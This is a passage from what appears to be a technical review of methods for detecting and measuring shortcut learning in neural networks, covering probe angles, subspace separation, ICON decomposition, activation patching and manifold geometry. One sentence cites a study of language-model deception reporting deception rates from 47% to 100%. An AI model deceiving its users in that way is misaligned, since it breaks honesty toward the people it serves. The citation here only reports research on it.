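|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 51 | 0.26–0.27 | 30.2 | 0.28 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 39 | 0.31–0.34 | 37.4 | 0.23 |
| Prefix | Llama | 30 | 0.09–0.15 | 14.0 | 0.007 |
| Prefix | Gemma | 15 | 0.08–0.14 | 11.5 | 0.009 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 15 | 0.10–0.15 | 15.0 | not reported |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 11 | 0.06–0.11 | 13.0 | not reported |

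The cosine separates capitals, which have the largest gaps, from the other two shortcuts, but otherwise it predicts gap size poorly. In the sweep, Llama's gap for prefixes was twice its gap for word overlap, at about the same cosine. In the penalty baseline, the prefix cosine was near zero, yet Llama still lost 14 points when the prefix was missing, about as large a gap as the one for word overlap. Singh treats the prefix as a negative control, a shortcut that is present but does little harm, but a gap this large suggests that the cosine failed to detect a harmful shortcut. For capitals, the model with the higher cosine had the smaller gap in both sets of runs.

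The test sentences may also explain part of the contrast between capitals and prefixes. SST-2, as usually distributed, is already in lower case, so every "clean" test sentence carries the cue for a positive label. A model that used only letter case would label them all positive and score about 50%, close to Llama's 49.0%. Sentences without a prefix carry neither label's cue, so a model that relies on prefixes can still classify them by their words. A fairer test would put "Speaker 2:" in front of positive sentences and count how many predictions change.

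Singh gives cosines only at 99% bias, so the paper does not show whether the cosine rises with the gap as bias increases, the relationship that matters most for the measure. Singh also gives no cosine for a network trained without bias. People often write angry messages in capitals, so the pretrained models may have represented capitals and negative tone along related directions before Singh trained them.

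### The probe set affects the angle

The angle between two probes also depends on the data used to fit them. Take the toy representation $(k,s)$, where $k=\pm1$ is the label and $s=\pm1$ the shortcut, and add independent noise of variance 1 to each coordinate. If label and shortcut have correlation $\rho$ in the probe set, least-squares probes point along

$$w_c\propto(2-\rho^2,\;\rho),\qquad w_s\propto(\rho,\;2-\rho^2).$$

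For the same network, the cosine between the task and shortcut directions is 0 at $\rho=0$, 0.10 at $\rho=0.1$, 0.53 at $\rho=0.5$ and 0.96 at $\rho=0.9$.

Singh's probe set for SST-2 has only 100 examples, some of them held out to test the probes. Unless the four combinations of label and shortcut are exactly equally common among the remaining examples, the label and shortcut will commonly correlate at 0.05 to 0.1 by chance. In the toy case, such correlations would produce cosines of the same size, so the prefix values of around 0.1 in the sweep could be mostly noise.

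Singh describes the probe set as balanced, with a 50/50 shortcut mix, but this description leaves open a larger problem. If Singh treated half the sentences as in training, capitals would appear only in negative sentences and have a correlation of 0.58 with the label. The cosine for capitals would then be high whatever the network had learned. This problem does not arise if Singh assigned capitals independently of sentiment.

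A correlation of that size matters in practice. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and domain, and varied the correlation between two of these properties in the data used to fit probes. The probes isolated each property about equally well at correlations up to 0.5, and less well above that. *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) addresses the same error by estimating the two directions together and forcing them to be orthogonal. This may help remove a shortcut, but it would make Singh's cosine zero by construction.

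### Two probes and neither is the classifier

Even with perfect probes, the measure ignores the output weights that determine the network's decision. In the first section's toy network, reliance on the background rose as these weights went from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.3)$ to $(1,2)$. With a balanced probe set, the label probe points along the first coordinate and the background probe along the second, so the cosine is 0 in all three cases. The measure can work only if fine-tuning also merges the two directions in the hidden layers. That may well happen when the whole network trains, but a network can rely on the background without it.

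A small angle between two probe directions can also mislead, because the features they read may barely interfere with each other. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, give each feature $i$ a representation vector $a_i$, which the feature adds to the activations, and a probe vector $b_i$, which reads the feature back. Feature $j$ disturbs the reading of feature $i$ only through the product $b_i\cdot a_j$, not through the angle between $b_i$ and $b_j$. They construct a case in which all the probes share a large component, so any two might have a cosine of 0.9, yet each probe barely responds to the other features. They also prove that this cannot happen if all the vectors have a length close to 1, so it is unclear how often real networks come close to this case.

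By the same logic, $w\cdot a_s$ is relevant to reliance, where $w$ is the network's own output vector and $a_s$ is the change in the representation when only the shortcut changes. It is 0, 0.3 and 2 for the three toy networks. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) draws a similar distinction between the direction that best separates two classes and the direction in which a representation moves when the feature flips. The two directions coincide if the feature is uncorrelated with all others, but can otherwise differ.

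*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) uses the classifier's weights to find shortcuts. Its method trains a linear classifier on the embeddings of a general model that places images and words in the same space, then ranks concepts that should be irrelevant to a class by how closely their embeddings match the class's weights. The shortcuts it found carried over to other networks and lowered accuracy on the tested ImageNet classes by up to 95%. Testing shortcuts this way is a more convincing check than a correlation between two probes, though the method requires a shared space for images and words.

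Two other results suggest caution about angles between fitted directions. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.018 between probes for a language model's sensitivity to two misleading cues, although the same attention heads carried the effects of both. Probes can therefore be almost perpendicular even when the model uses the same attention heads for both cues. In experiments on deception, *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that the cosine between two fitted directions in the final layer stayed between 0.53 and 0.59 across four conditions, while the deception rate ranged from 47% to 100%.

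### Penalising the angle

Singh also turned the measure into a training penalty. The loss becomes

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+0.1\,L_{\text{CDRE}},$$

where the second term discourages the label and shortcut readings of the last layer from varying together. After the first 50 steps, the procedure refits the probes every 10 steps on a balanced pool of examples. This table gives accuracy without the shortcut, in per cent, at 99% bias. The last column is Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains once, finds the training errors, and trains again with those examples counted five times.

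| Shortcut | Model | Ordinary training | With penalty | JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6 | 79.6 | 67.9 |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2 | 71.2 | 62.7 |
| Prefix | Llama | 86.0 | 85.8 | 88.1 |
| Prefix | Gemma | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2 | 90.2 | 81.6 |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3 | 91.3 | 81.6 |

Singh concludes that the penalty helps where the cosine is high and has no effect where it is near zero, so practitioners could use the cosine to decide when mitigation is worthwhile.

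However, the gains are oddly uniform. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, and both prefix results change by exactly $-0.2$. Even if the true gain were 10 points in every case, a test set of 2,000 examples would normally make the measured gains vary by 0.7 points or more, so exact agreement across two tasks and two models would be a rare coincidence. Each result also comes from a single random seed. The appendix plots three more seeds for the sweep, but the extra curves are labelled "illustrative" in the plot titles. The gains need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

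Even if the gains are real, they don't show that the angle caused them. The penalty uses a balanced pool with labels for both sentiment and shortcut, which ordinary training and JTT don't have. Kirichenko and colleagues obtained large gains on other datasets just by refitting the output layer on balanced data, so that method would have been a better comparison. For capitals, the penalty reduced the cosines to 0.07 and 0.05, but gaps of 20 and 27 points remained. For prefixes, where the cosine indicated that mitigation was pointless, JTT raised Llama's accuracy by 2.1 points.

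Removing a shortcut's directions can also improve performance on some datasets while worsening it on others. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts and can learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. The directions for dataset and for malice partly overlapped. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset lowered performance on held-out datasets by 1.75 points overall, but the changes on individual datasets ranged from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4.

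### Separate subspaces for object and background

The idea that a network should keep core and spurious features apart is older than Singh's measure, and the earlier evidence from images is better. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, trained 170 image networks on each of two datasets, with objects pasted onto plain colours in one and onto scenes in the other. They compared whole subspaces instead of single directions. To measure separation, they varied the object while holding the background fixed and recorded the variance this caused in the representation, $\operatorname{var}_{\text{obj}}$. They then measured how much of it fell inside the subspace that encodes backgrounds:

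$$\text{factorisation}=1-\frac{\operatorname{var}_{\text{obj}\mid\text{bg}}}{\operatorname{var}_{\text{obj}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that changing the object does not affect the background subspace. Two other measures of separation used probes and distances between images. A fourth measured weight, meaning how much more the representation or output changes when the object is swapped than when the background is.

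Each network was tested on clear objects with random backgrounds and, separately, on blurred or otherwise corrupted objects with their usual backgrounds. The main analysis predicted the average of the two accuracies, but the results for random backgrounds bear more directly on shortcuts. In the dataset with scenes, ID accuracy and training method together explained 27% of the variation between networks on the random-background test. Adding the separation measures raised this to 78%, and adding the weight measure instead raised it to 98%. In the dataset with plain colours, the figures were 51%, 95% and 98%. All these figures are for networks left out of the fit. The measures therefore add substantially to what ID accuracy predicts, a baseline that Singh's study doesn't include.

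However, 110 of the 170 networks in each set came from Ying and colleagues' own training method, at 11 settings that control how much the network attends to the background. A measure of that emphasis should therefore predict the result well. The weight measure also includes the change in the network's output when the background changes, which is close to the definition of reliance. Its success confirms that reliance matters for random backgrounds, but is weaker evidence that hidden-layer geometry can reveal reliance.

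Their intervention is more informative about geometry. In ten ordinarily trained networks, they rotated the representations so that the object subspace overlapped more with the directions of variation within a class, without changing the output layer. On the scene dataset, factorisation fell from 0.016 to 0.002 and accuracy on random backgrounds fell from 43% to 35%. Accuracy on corrupted objects rose from 83% to 87%, so the rotation made the networks more dependent on background rather than simply damaging them. But factorisation was close to zero even before the rotation, on a scale that goes up to 1, so a low absolute value would be a poor warning sign.

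Across the whole collection, networks that did better on random backgrounds did worse on corrupted objects, with correlations of $-0.94$ and $-0.88$. Whether separation is desirable therefore depends on how often the network will be given objects that are hard to see.

### A shortcut subspace without shortcut labels

Both approaches so far need labels for the shortcut. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *ShortcutProbe*, try to learn the shortcut's subspace from the network's mistakes. If the network calls both a real waterbird and some landbird "waterbird", the two images may share a feature that drives the prediction but does not define the class. The method works as follows:

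1. Take held-out examples on which the network is confident, and pair those with low loss (roughly, correct predictions) with those with high loss (roughly, errors).
2. Learn a subspace of $K$ dimensions such that the output layer, given only the part of each representation inside it, still returns the shared prediction. A second term keeps that part close to the full representation.
3. Retrain the output layer to classify the examples correctly while doing badly on the parts inside the subspace.

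Unlike a pair of probes, the subspace is defined through the output layer, so it consists of directions the classifier responds to. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds, from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA, from 67.0% to 74.3% on MultiNLI and from 58.5% to 79.9% on CivilComments. Last-layer retraining on the same held-out data, balanced by class, reached 90.3%, 72.2%, 72.6% and 76.6%, in the same order. The advantage over retraining was 11.2 percentage points on CelebA but only 0.5 on Waterbirds.

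It is less certain that the subspace contains the shortcut. On a set of chest X-rays, Zheng and colleagues replaced the learned subspace with a random one, and retraining still worked better than it did without a subspace. The best value of $K$ was 6, the number of spurious attributes in that dataset, but this is a single case. The method also returns a subspace for every network that makes errors, including one that confuses two species because their bills look alike. It has good results as a repair, but nobody has shown that it can distinguish a network with a shortcut from one without.

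### Length, angle and the token that matters

All these measures concern direction, but the size of a feature's effect on the representation also matters. Suppose a core feature moves the representation by $u$ or $-u$ and a shortcut moves it by $v$ or $-v$, and the two always agree in training. The class means lie at $u+v$ and $-(u+v)$, and a simple probe reads along the line between them. A bias-conflicting example, at $u-v$, then has the score

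$$(u+v)\cdot(u-v)=\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2.$$

The angle between $u$ and $v$ cancels out, so if the shortcut's effect vector is twice as long as the core feature's, the probe follows the shortcut at any angle.

Tests on Qwen3-1.7B, another small language model, support this account more strongly for probes than for fine-tuned models. The tests covered 663 pairs drawn from 37 text features, including language, capital letters and lying. The two features in each pair always agreed in training, so the classifier's answers on held-out texts where they disagreed showed which one it had learned. The length of a feature's effect, averaged over all the tokens of a passage, predicted well which feature a probe on the pretrained model followed. For the fully fine-tuned model, the rank correlation between this averaged length and strength was only 0.63, but it was 0.85 when length was measured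 at the final token, where the model gives its answer.

Short markers, such as a planted word or a fixed opening sentence, influenced the fine-tuned model far more than their small average effect would suggest. This may be why the cosine missed the speaker prefixes. A prefix takes up only a few tokens at the start of a sentence, and Singh averaged over all the sentence's tokens. Classifiers built on such models usually use only the last token, so a probe on the average could miss the prefix's effect on them.

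The prompt also matters. When it named the intended feature, the fine-tuned model usually shifted towards using that feature, but its representation of the passage barely changed. A diagnostic based only on that representation would have missed the improvement.

Examples in which task and shortcut disagree allow a measure that takes distance into account. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies one to models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Suppose a robot gets the instruction for one task in a scene that usually accompanies another. With $h$ for the model's representation and $c_{\text{task}}$ and $c_{\text{cue}}$ for its average representations of the two familiar situations, the measure is

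$$m=\frac{\lVert h-c_{\text{task}}\rVert-\lVert h-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}}-c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}.$$

A positive value means that the representation is closer to the one that matches the scene. Across 21 combinations of model and camera viewpoint, $m$ correlated strongly with the models' reliance on the visual shortcut. Computing $m$ requires conflicting examples, which could also be used to test reliance directly. But it uses only the first observation from each example, so researchers can estimate reliance without running the robot through the whole task.

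## Shortcuts that are encoded but not used

Clusters, spread and probe angles show what a network encodes, but they are not enough to show whether it relies on a shortcut. Researchers have tried to test for reliance by comparing biased networks with copies trained without the shortcut, and by altering part of the computation to see whether the prediction changes.

### The same patterns in a biased and an unbiased network

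Gröbner, Arnold and Clement (2026), in *Representation Is Not Reliance*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, did both for image networks:

1. They trained a network on images with a shortcut and ran an automated search for concepts, meaning visual patterns that recur in its hidden layers. Nobody has to know beforehand what the shortcut looks like.
2. They followed each pattern from layer to layer to see where it becomes predictive of the label.
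3. They looked for the same patterns in a network trained without the shortcut bias. Example images define each concept, so it carries over to a network with different units.
4. They weakened the suspected shortcuts and measured the effect on the predictions.

In the biased network, the concepts predicted the label on biased data but not after the distribution shifted. The unbiased network still represented these concepts. The concepts' examples remained separable from other examples and corresponded to coherent regions of the image, and the concepts predicted the label again when the biased distribution returned.

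That last result does not by itself show reliance. In the first section's toy network with weights $(1,0)$, the output does not depend on the background coordinate. That coordinate still matches the label for 95% of images in a set mixed like the Waterbirds training set, and for 50% in a balanced set. How well an encoded concept predicts the label depends on the data, so a diagnostic based on that quantity would flag an unbiased network whenever someone ran it on biased images.

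The patterns stayed traceable through most layers and weakened only in the final stage, where the network pools its feature map over positions. Pooling can weaken a pattern even if the network still uses the shortcut. In a ResNet-50, a small artefact that fills one of the 49 positions contributes only 1/49 of the average. Most of the geometric measurements described so far use the penultimate layer, which comes after this pooling.

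The interventions are the better evidence of whether a model uses a shortcut. Weakening the shortcuts changed how much the predictions relied on them, and the effect came from localised regions of the image. A diffuse shortcut, such as overall texture or brightness, might behave differently.

### Readable without effect, and the reverse

Huang and Chang (2025) found the same gap between what is encoded and what is used inside a single network that had no shortcut. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, they trained a vision transformer (ViT) to count black shapes. A ViT splits an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each one. It reads its answer from a separate CLS token. They fitted linear probes for the count, then copied tokens from one image's run into another's, a technique called activation patching.

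In the final layers, probes on the tokens for the shapes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but replacing those tokens did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probes did much worse, yet replacing the tokens could flip the answer from 1 to 2. The experiments covered 20 image pairs and one trained network, so they show that what probes can recover may differ from what affects the answer, but not how often this happens.

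A poor probe result therefore doesn't rule out reliance on a feature. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a more extreme case in Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. A direction that had a very strong effect under intervention distinguished two kinds of task with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

### Accounting for the other concepts

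Probes also raise false alarms because concepts correlate with each other. If a network detects melanoma and most melanoma photographs in the test data show a ruler, a probe can recover the ruler from the network's representation of melanoma. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, address this problem by analysing all the annotated concepts together. Their method divides the variance of a layer among the concepts and the label:

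1. Put the layer's activations in a matrix $H$, and the concepts and the label in a matrix $C$. Scale every column to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Find the weighted sum of units $Hu$ and the weighted sum of concepts $Cv$ with the largest covariance, where $u$ and $v$ have length 1. Subtract both from the data and repeat, until a new pair adds less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
3. For each pair, regress $Hu$ on the concepts one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight in $v$. Each concept gets credit only for variance that the earlier ones did not explain.
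4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and divide by the layer's total variance.

The shares and an unexplained remainder sum to 1. A large remainder means that the list of concepts is incomplete or that the layer encodes some of them non-linearly.

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on synthetic images, where they could find the true shares by changing one property in the image generator. They scored each method by total variation distance, which is 0 for perfect recovery and 1 for complete disagreement. In the penultimate layer, ICON's error was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven alternatives. Raising the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts from 0 to 0.6 multiplied the irrelevant concepts' measured importance by 8 to 12 with a linear probe and by at most 1.2 with ICON.

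On photographs of skin lesions, ICON removed two kinds of false alarm. The first comes from a concept that correlates with the label. Rane and colleagues pasted a microscope lens into melanoma images and audited a network that had never seen the lens in training. As the correlation between lens and melanoma in the audit data rose from 0.30 to 0.94, the probe's score for the lens rose to as much as 12% of the total over all concepts, while ICON's stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The second comes from a concept that correlates with a real shortcut. When they audited a network that did rely on the lens, using images in which a timestamp often appeared with it, the probe's score for the timestamp rose with the correlation, but ICON's was again below 1%. ICON still detected the lens when it was a shortcut in training. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma images,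 its score for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

In hidden layers, however, ICON still measures encoding. For the toy network with weights $(1,0)$ and balanced images, it would assign half the variance of the hidden layer to the background, but none of the variance of the output. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers. The lens appeared in the early layers of both the clean and the biased network, but it kept a large share of the variance up to the output only in the biased one. At the output, ordinary multiple regression was slightly more accurate than ICON on the synthetic images (an error of 0.14 against 0.15), so it may be enough for someone who only wants to know about reliance.

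The rule in step 3 reduces false alarms by giving shared variance to the strongest concept, and this can hide a weaker one. The effect is easy to calculate for the output of the three toy networks:

| Output weights (bird, background) | Background's share, balanced images | Background's share, 95% aligned images |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0% | 0% |
| (1, 0.3) | 8% | 1% |
| (1, 2) | 80% | 98% |

With weights $(1,0.3)$, the background moves the scores by the same amount in both cases, but its share falls almost to zero on skewed data. A small share is reassuring only if the audit data contains enough bias-conflicting examples.

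Rane and colleagues checked two brain-scan models by other means. One distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. Retraining on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated lowered accuracy to 53.3%, close to chance. This supports ICON's diagnosis, though having fewer scans could explain part of the drop. The other model predicted age. The probe ranked employment status highest after age itself, but a statistical test found no significant dependence of the predictions on employment status once age and the other leading concepts were known. The test did find small dependencies on three concepts, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

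### Units that respond to the shortcut region

If a network kept its shortcut in a few separate units, repairing it would be simple. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, looked for such units with a neuron spurious score. For unit $i$ and image $j$, they used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heat map of the image regions behind a unit's activation, and kept only the hottest pixels as a mask $b_{ij}$. With $m_j$ for a mask of the shortcut, such as the background, the score is

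$$s_i=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the masks pixel by pixel. It is the average share of the unit's hot region that lies on the shortcut.

A ResNet-18, a convolutional network, was trained on images of skin lesions with coloured patches as the shortcut. Its unit scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Some units responded almost only to the patch and some almost only to the lesion, while many in between responded to the patch in some images and the lesion in others. Disconnecting the units that scored above 0.7 raised worst-group accuracy only from 37% to 40%. Vision transformers (ViTs) had lower scores and no clear set of shortcut units, and some of their attention heads linked the lesion and the patch.

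Two kinds of repair show that the average score is a poor guide to reliance. One retrains the last layer on balanced groups, and the other, PruSC, prunes connections throughout the network.

| Network and dataset | Repair | Worst-group accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | last layer | 37% → 71% | 0.40 → 0.39 |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | PruSC | 37% → 73% | 0.40 → 0.18 |
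| ResNet-18, Waterbirds | last layer | 46% → 82% | 0.45 → 0.42 |
| ViT-B/16, skin lesions | last layer | 16% → 76% | 0.23 → 0.26 |
| ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | last layer | 66% → 86% | 0.14 → 0.14 |

Two repairs of the same network gave almost the same accuracy, but only one lowered the score. On skin lesions, the ViT had a lower score and a much lower worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-18 before repair. The score also depends on the size of the shortcut region. If the background fills 80% of a photograph, a heat map placed at random would score 0.8, so an average of 0.45 on Waterbirds may mean that the units favour the bird.

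Le and colleagues also pruned the ResNet-18 to remove the components that encode patches. The network then treated images with and without a patch more alike, but its accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch fell from 57% to 49%. They conclude that some connections carry information about both the patch and malignancy. Pruning itself might have caused some of the drop in accuracy, though *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, 2024) also warns that removing a shortcut after training can remove features the task needs.

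### Encoding early, forgetting late?

In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) located shortcuts by their effect on accuracy. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the output layer, and trained hybrids in which some blocks learned from clean data and others from skewed data. They trained the blocks side by side on matching batches so that only the skew differed.

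Let $e_c$ and $e_s$ be the error rates, on clean test images, of networks trained entirely on clean and entirely on skewed data. Let $e_{cs}(i)$ be the error when the first $i$ blocks come from the clean network and the rest learn from skewed data, and $e_{sc}(i)$ the error in the opposite arrangement. Then

$$\text{encoding}(i)=\frac{e_s-e_{cs}(i)}{e_s-e_c},\qquad \text{forgetting}(i)=\frac{e_{sc}(i)-e_c}{e_s-e_c}.$$

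Encoding is the share of the extra error that disappears when the early blocks learn from clean data. Forgetting is the share that remains when the early blocks learn from skewed data and everything after them learns from clean data. The table shows how much each further block adds to these shares, in per cent, when 127 of every 128 training images carry the skew. DeiT-Ti is a small ViT.

| Network, dataset, measure | Block 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Output |
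|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti, CIFAR-10 with watermark, encoding | 1.1 | 40.3 | 39.5 | 15.1 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds, encoding | 6.7 | 11.7 | 18.9 | 27.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-18, CelebA, encoding | 0.7 | −3.2 | 9.2 | 23.0 | 64.5 | 6.2 |
| DeiT-Ti, CIFAR-10 with watermark, forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.0 | 80.6 |
| ResNet-18, Waterbirds, forgetting | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 28.6 | 67.0 |
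| ResNet-18, CelebA, forgetting | −0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 80.2 |

Tsoy and Konstantinov summarise this by saying that shallow layers mostly encode the shortcut and deep layers mostly forget the core feature. This fits the watermark in DeiT-Ti well. On Waterbirds and CelebA, however, the last block before the output contributes most to encoding, so "before the output layer" would be more accurate than "shallow".

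The term "forgetting" can also mislead. The 67.0 for Waterbirds means that training only the output layer on clean data, on top of skewed hidden layers, removes 67% of the extra error. The hidden layers must therefore have kept much of the core feature, as Kirichenko and colleagues found by retraining the last layer. The error that the table assigns to the output layer comes from failing to use the core feature. Only the 28.6% assigned to block 5, and the small share assigned to earlier blocks, suggest that the feature became harder to recover.

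In the encoding rows, an output layer trained on skewed data, on top of clean hidden layers, caused almost none of the extra error on Waterbirds. Gröbner and colleagues' results suggest that an unbiased network might still encode the background. If it does, a biased output layer evidently makes little use of it. A plausible reason is that clean training separates the birds so well that the background adds nothing. Similarly, in the earlier linear calculation, the shortcut gets no weight when the core feature is noise-free.

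The dataset alone accounted for 45.7% of the variance in where encoding occurred, and the architecture for 26.3%. For forgetting, the largest factors were the optimiser (33.5%) and how common the skew was (21.0%). A diagnostic that always inspects the same layer will therefore work better on some networks than others.

### Changing the feature and holding the rest fixed

These studies point to a common test, which is to change the suspected shortcut or its representation, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the prediction changes. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) applies this test to the input by adding a small patch to 9,000 images of objects other than automobiles. The patch changed 33.5% of predictions for a network that had learned it as a shortcut and 1.2% for its clean counterpart. This test measures reliance as defined at the start and requires no data from the hidden layers.

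Some shortcuts are easier to change in an image than others. Adding a patch is trivial, and in datasets such as Waterbirds, researchers can paste the same bird onto another background. Neither is possible with natural medical images. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) uses a generative model to produce the X-ray that a patient would have had under a different condition. This exposes shortcuts without an unbiased test set, but it assumes that no unrecorded factor influences both the changed property and the image, which is likely to fail in real data, according to the paper. If the generator also alters signs of disease, a changed prediction could be correct.

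Tests that intervene inside the network take more work. Tsoy and Konstantinov trained 3,840 hybrid networks, whereas ICON needs one trained network and a few hundred annotated images. It makes sense to identify suspected shortcuts with the observational method first and then test only those with interventions, as Rane and colleagues also recommend.

An intervention in the wrong place can miss a shortcut that the network uses. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran networks on pairs of images with and without a cue $q$, such as the original background. At layer $l$, they replaced the representation at the cue's positions with its counterpart from the cue-free run. If $z$ is the score of the predicted class, the share of the cue's effect that this removes is

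$$W_l=\frac{z(x)-z_l^{\text{swapped}}}{z(x)-z(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

A $W_l$ of 1 means that the swap works as well as removing the cue from the image, and 0 means that it does nothing. In a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, $W_l$ fell to a persistently low level in 91% of cases, typically about 61% of the way through the network. The cue still affected the prediction, but its influence had spread to other positions. A researcher who tried only a late swap would wrongly conclude that the network ignored the background. Replacing the whole layer would give $W_l=1$ at any depth, but it would not show which positions carry the cue's influence.

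Interactions between units cause a different error. Suppose a shortcut activates two units and the output responds if either is active. Swapping one unit changes nothing, so each looks unused. If the output needs both, swapping either one removes the entire effect, so the two contributions add up to 200%. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) that the usual patching estimate mixes a component's own effect with such interactions. These interactions are large in practice. When Tsoy and Konstantinov tested single blocks of DeiT-Ti on the watermark, the blocks' contributions added up to about 151% for encoding and about 3% for forgetting.

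A swap can also change more than the intended feature. In Huang and Chang's counting network, replacing the token of a square that was present in both images still changed the count, because the token held traces of the rest of the picture. Swapping the tokens at a bird's positions in a middle layer could likewise transfer some information about the background.

Finally, an intervention can make an unused feature look used. Let a representation be $(s,d)$, where $s=\pm1$ encodes the background and $d$ is 0 for every real image, and let the output read only $d$, so that the network ignores the background. Suppose a researcher takes a water image at $(1,0)$ and replaces only its component along the diagonal direction $(1,1)$ with that of a land image at $(-1,0)$. The result is $(0,-1)$, a state that no real image produces, and the output moves from 0 to $-1$. Swapping the whole vector instead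 gives $(-1,0)$, a state that real land images produce, and the output correctly stays at 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows that common interventions shift representations away from their natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because the output does not respond to them, but others activate pathways in the network and distort the conclusion.

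## Compressed class manifolds and performance on new data

Changing a feature and watching the output only tests for a shortcut that somebody already suspects. If nobody suspects one and there is no data from the new setting, a researcher can only measure the network on familiar data and look for signs that it will fail later. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, compare this approach to medicine, where doctors linked cholesterol to heart disease before they understood the mechanism. They use compression as a warning sign. Among networks of similar accuracy, those whose class manifolds vary in fewer directions do worse on new data. They suggest that such networks have learned shortcuts.

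*Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hazratian and Zia, 2026) reports nearly the opposite, that networks with simpler and smoother class representations do better on new data. The first study tested networks on unfamiliar classes, while this one mostly used unfamiliar pictures of the old classes. That difference explains much of the disagreement and weakens the link between compression and shortcuts.

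### How many dimensions the classes need

Chou and colleagues measure separability by projecting the representations of two classes onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions. If the classes are small and far apart, a flat boundary can still separate them after most of the dimensions are removed. The critical number of neurons, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which separation succeeds at least half the time. The manifold capacity is the number of classes $P$ divided by $N_{\text{crit}}$, so easily separated classes have a high capacity. A max-margin classifier instead uses the single best direction in the full space.

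There is a formula for $N_{\text{crit}}$ that avoids trying thousands of projections. Flip the sign of every point in the class labelled $-1$, so that a boundary through the origin separates the classes if all the points now lie on one side of it. Let $K$ be the cone of all non-negative combinations of these points. In the form used by Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*,

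$$N_{\text{crit}}\approx\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\lVert \operatorname{proj}_K t\rVert^2\right],$$

where $t$ is a random Gaussian vector, and the average also runs over the ways of labelling the classes. For a flat subspace with $k$ dimensions this average is exactly $k$, so for a cone it works as a dimension count that need not be a whole number. If each class is a single point and the two points lie at right angles, the cone is a quarter of a plane and the count is 1. One random dimension does separate two such points half the time.

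The projection of $t$ onto the cone is a weighted mixture of data points. Each class's share of the mixture, rescaled so that its weights sum to 1, is that class's anchor point for $t$. Anchor points are like the support vectors of a max-margin classifier, but averaged over many random views. Points that matter for separating the classes get more weight than points deep inside a cloud. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky introduced the first geometric measures based on anchor points in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (2017), where they computed a manifold's radius from the mean squared length of its anchor points.

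The newer framework, GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), splits each anchor point into its average over all $t$, called the centre, and a deviation from it. Let $a$ be the squared length in the formula above. Let $b$ be the same quantity calculated from the deviations alone, and $c$ a smaller version of $b$ that also takes the centres into account. The three GLUE measures are

$$D_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b]}{P},\qquad R_{\text{eff}}^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[b]-\mathbb{E}[c]},\qquad \Psi_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[c]}{\mathbb{E}[a]},$$

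and together they give

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1+R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}.$$

Substituting the definitions cancels everything except $\mathbb{E}[a]$, so this equation holds by construction. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ counts the directions in which a class varies, with extra weight on variation that matters for separation. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of that variation relative to the centres.

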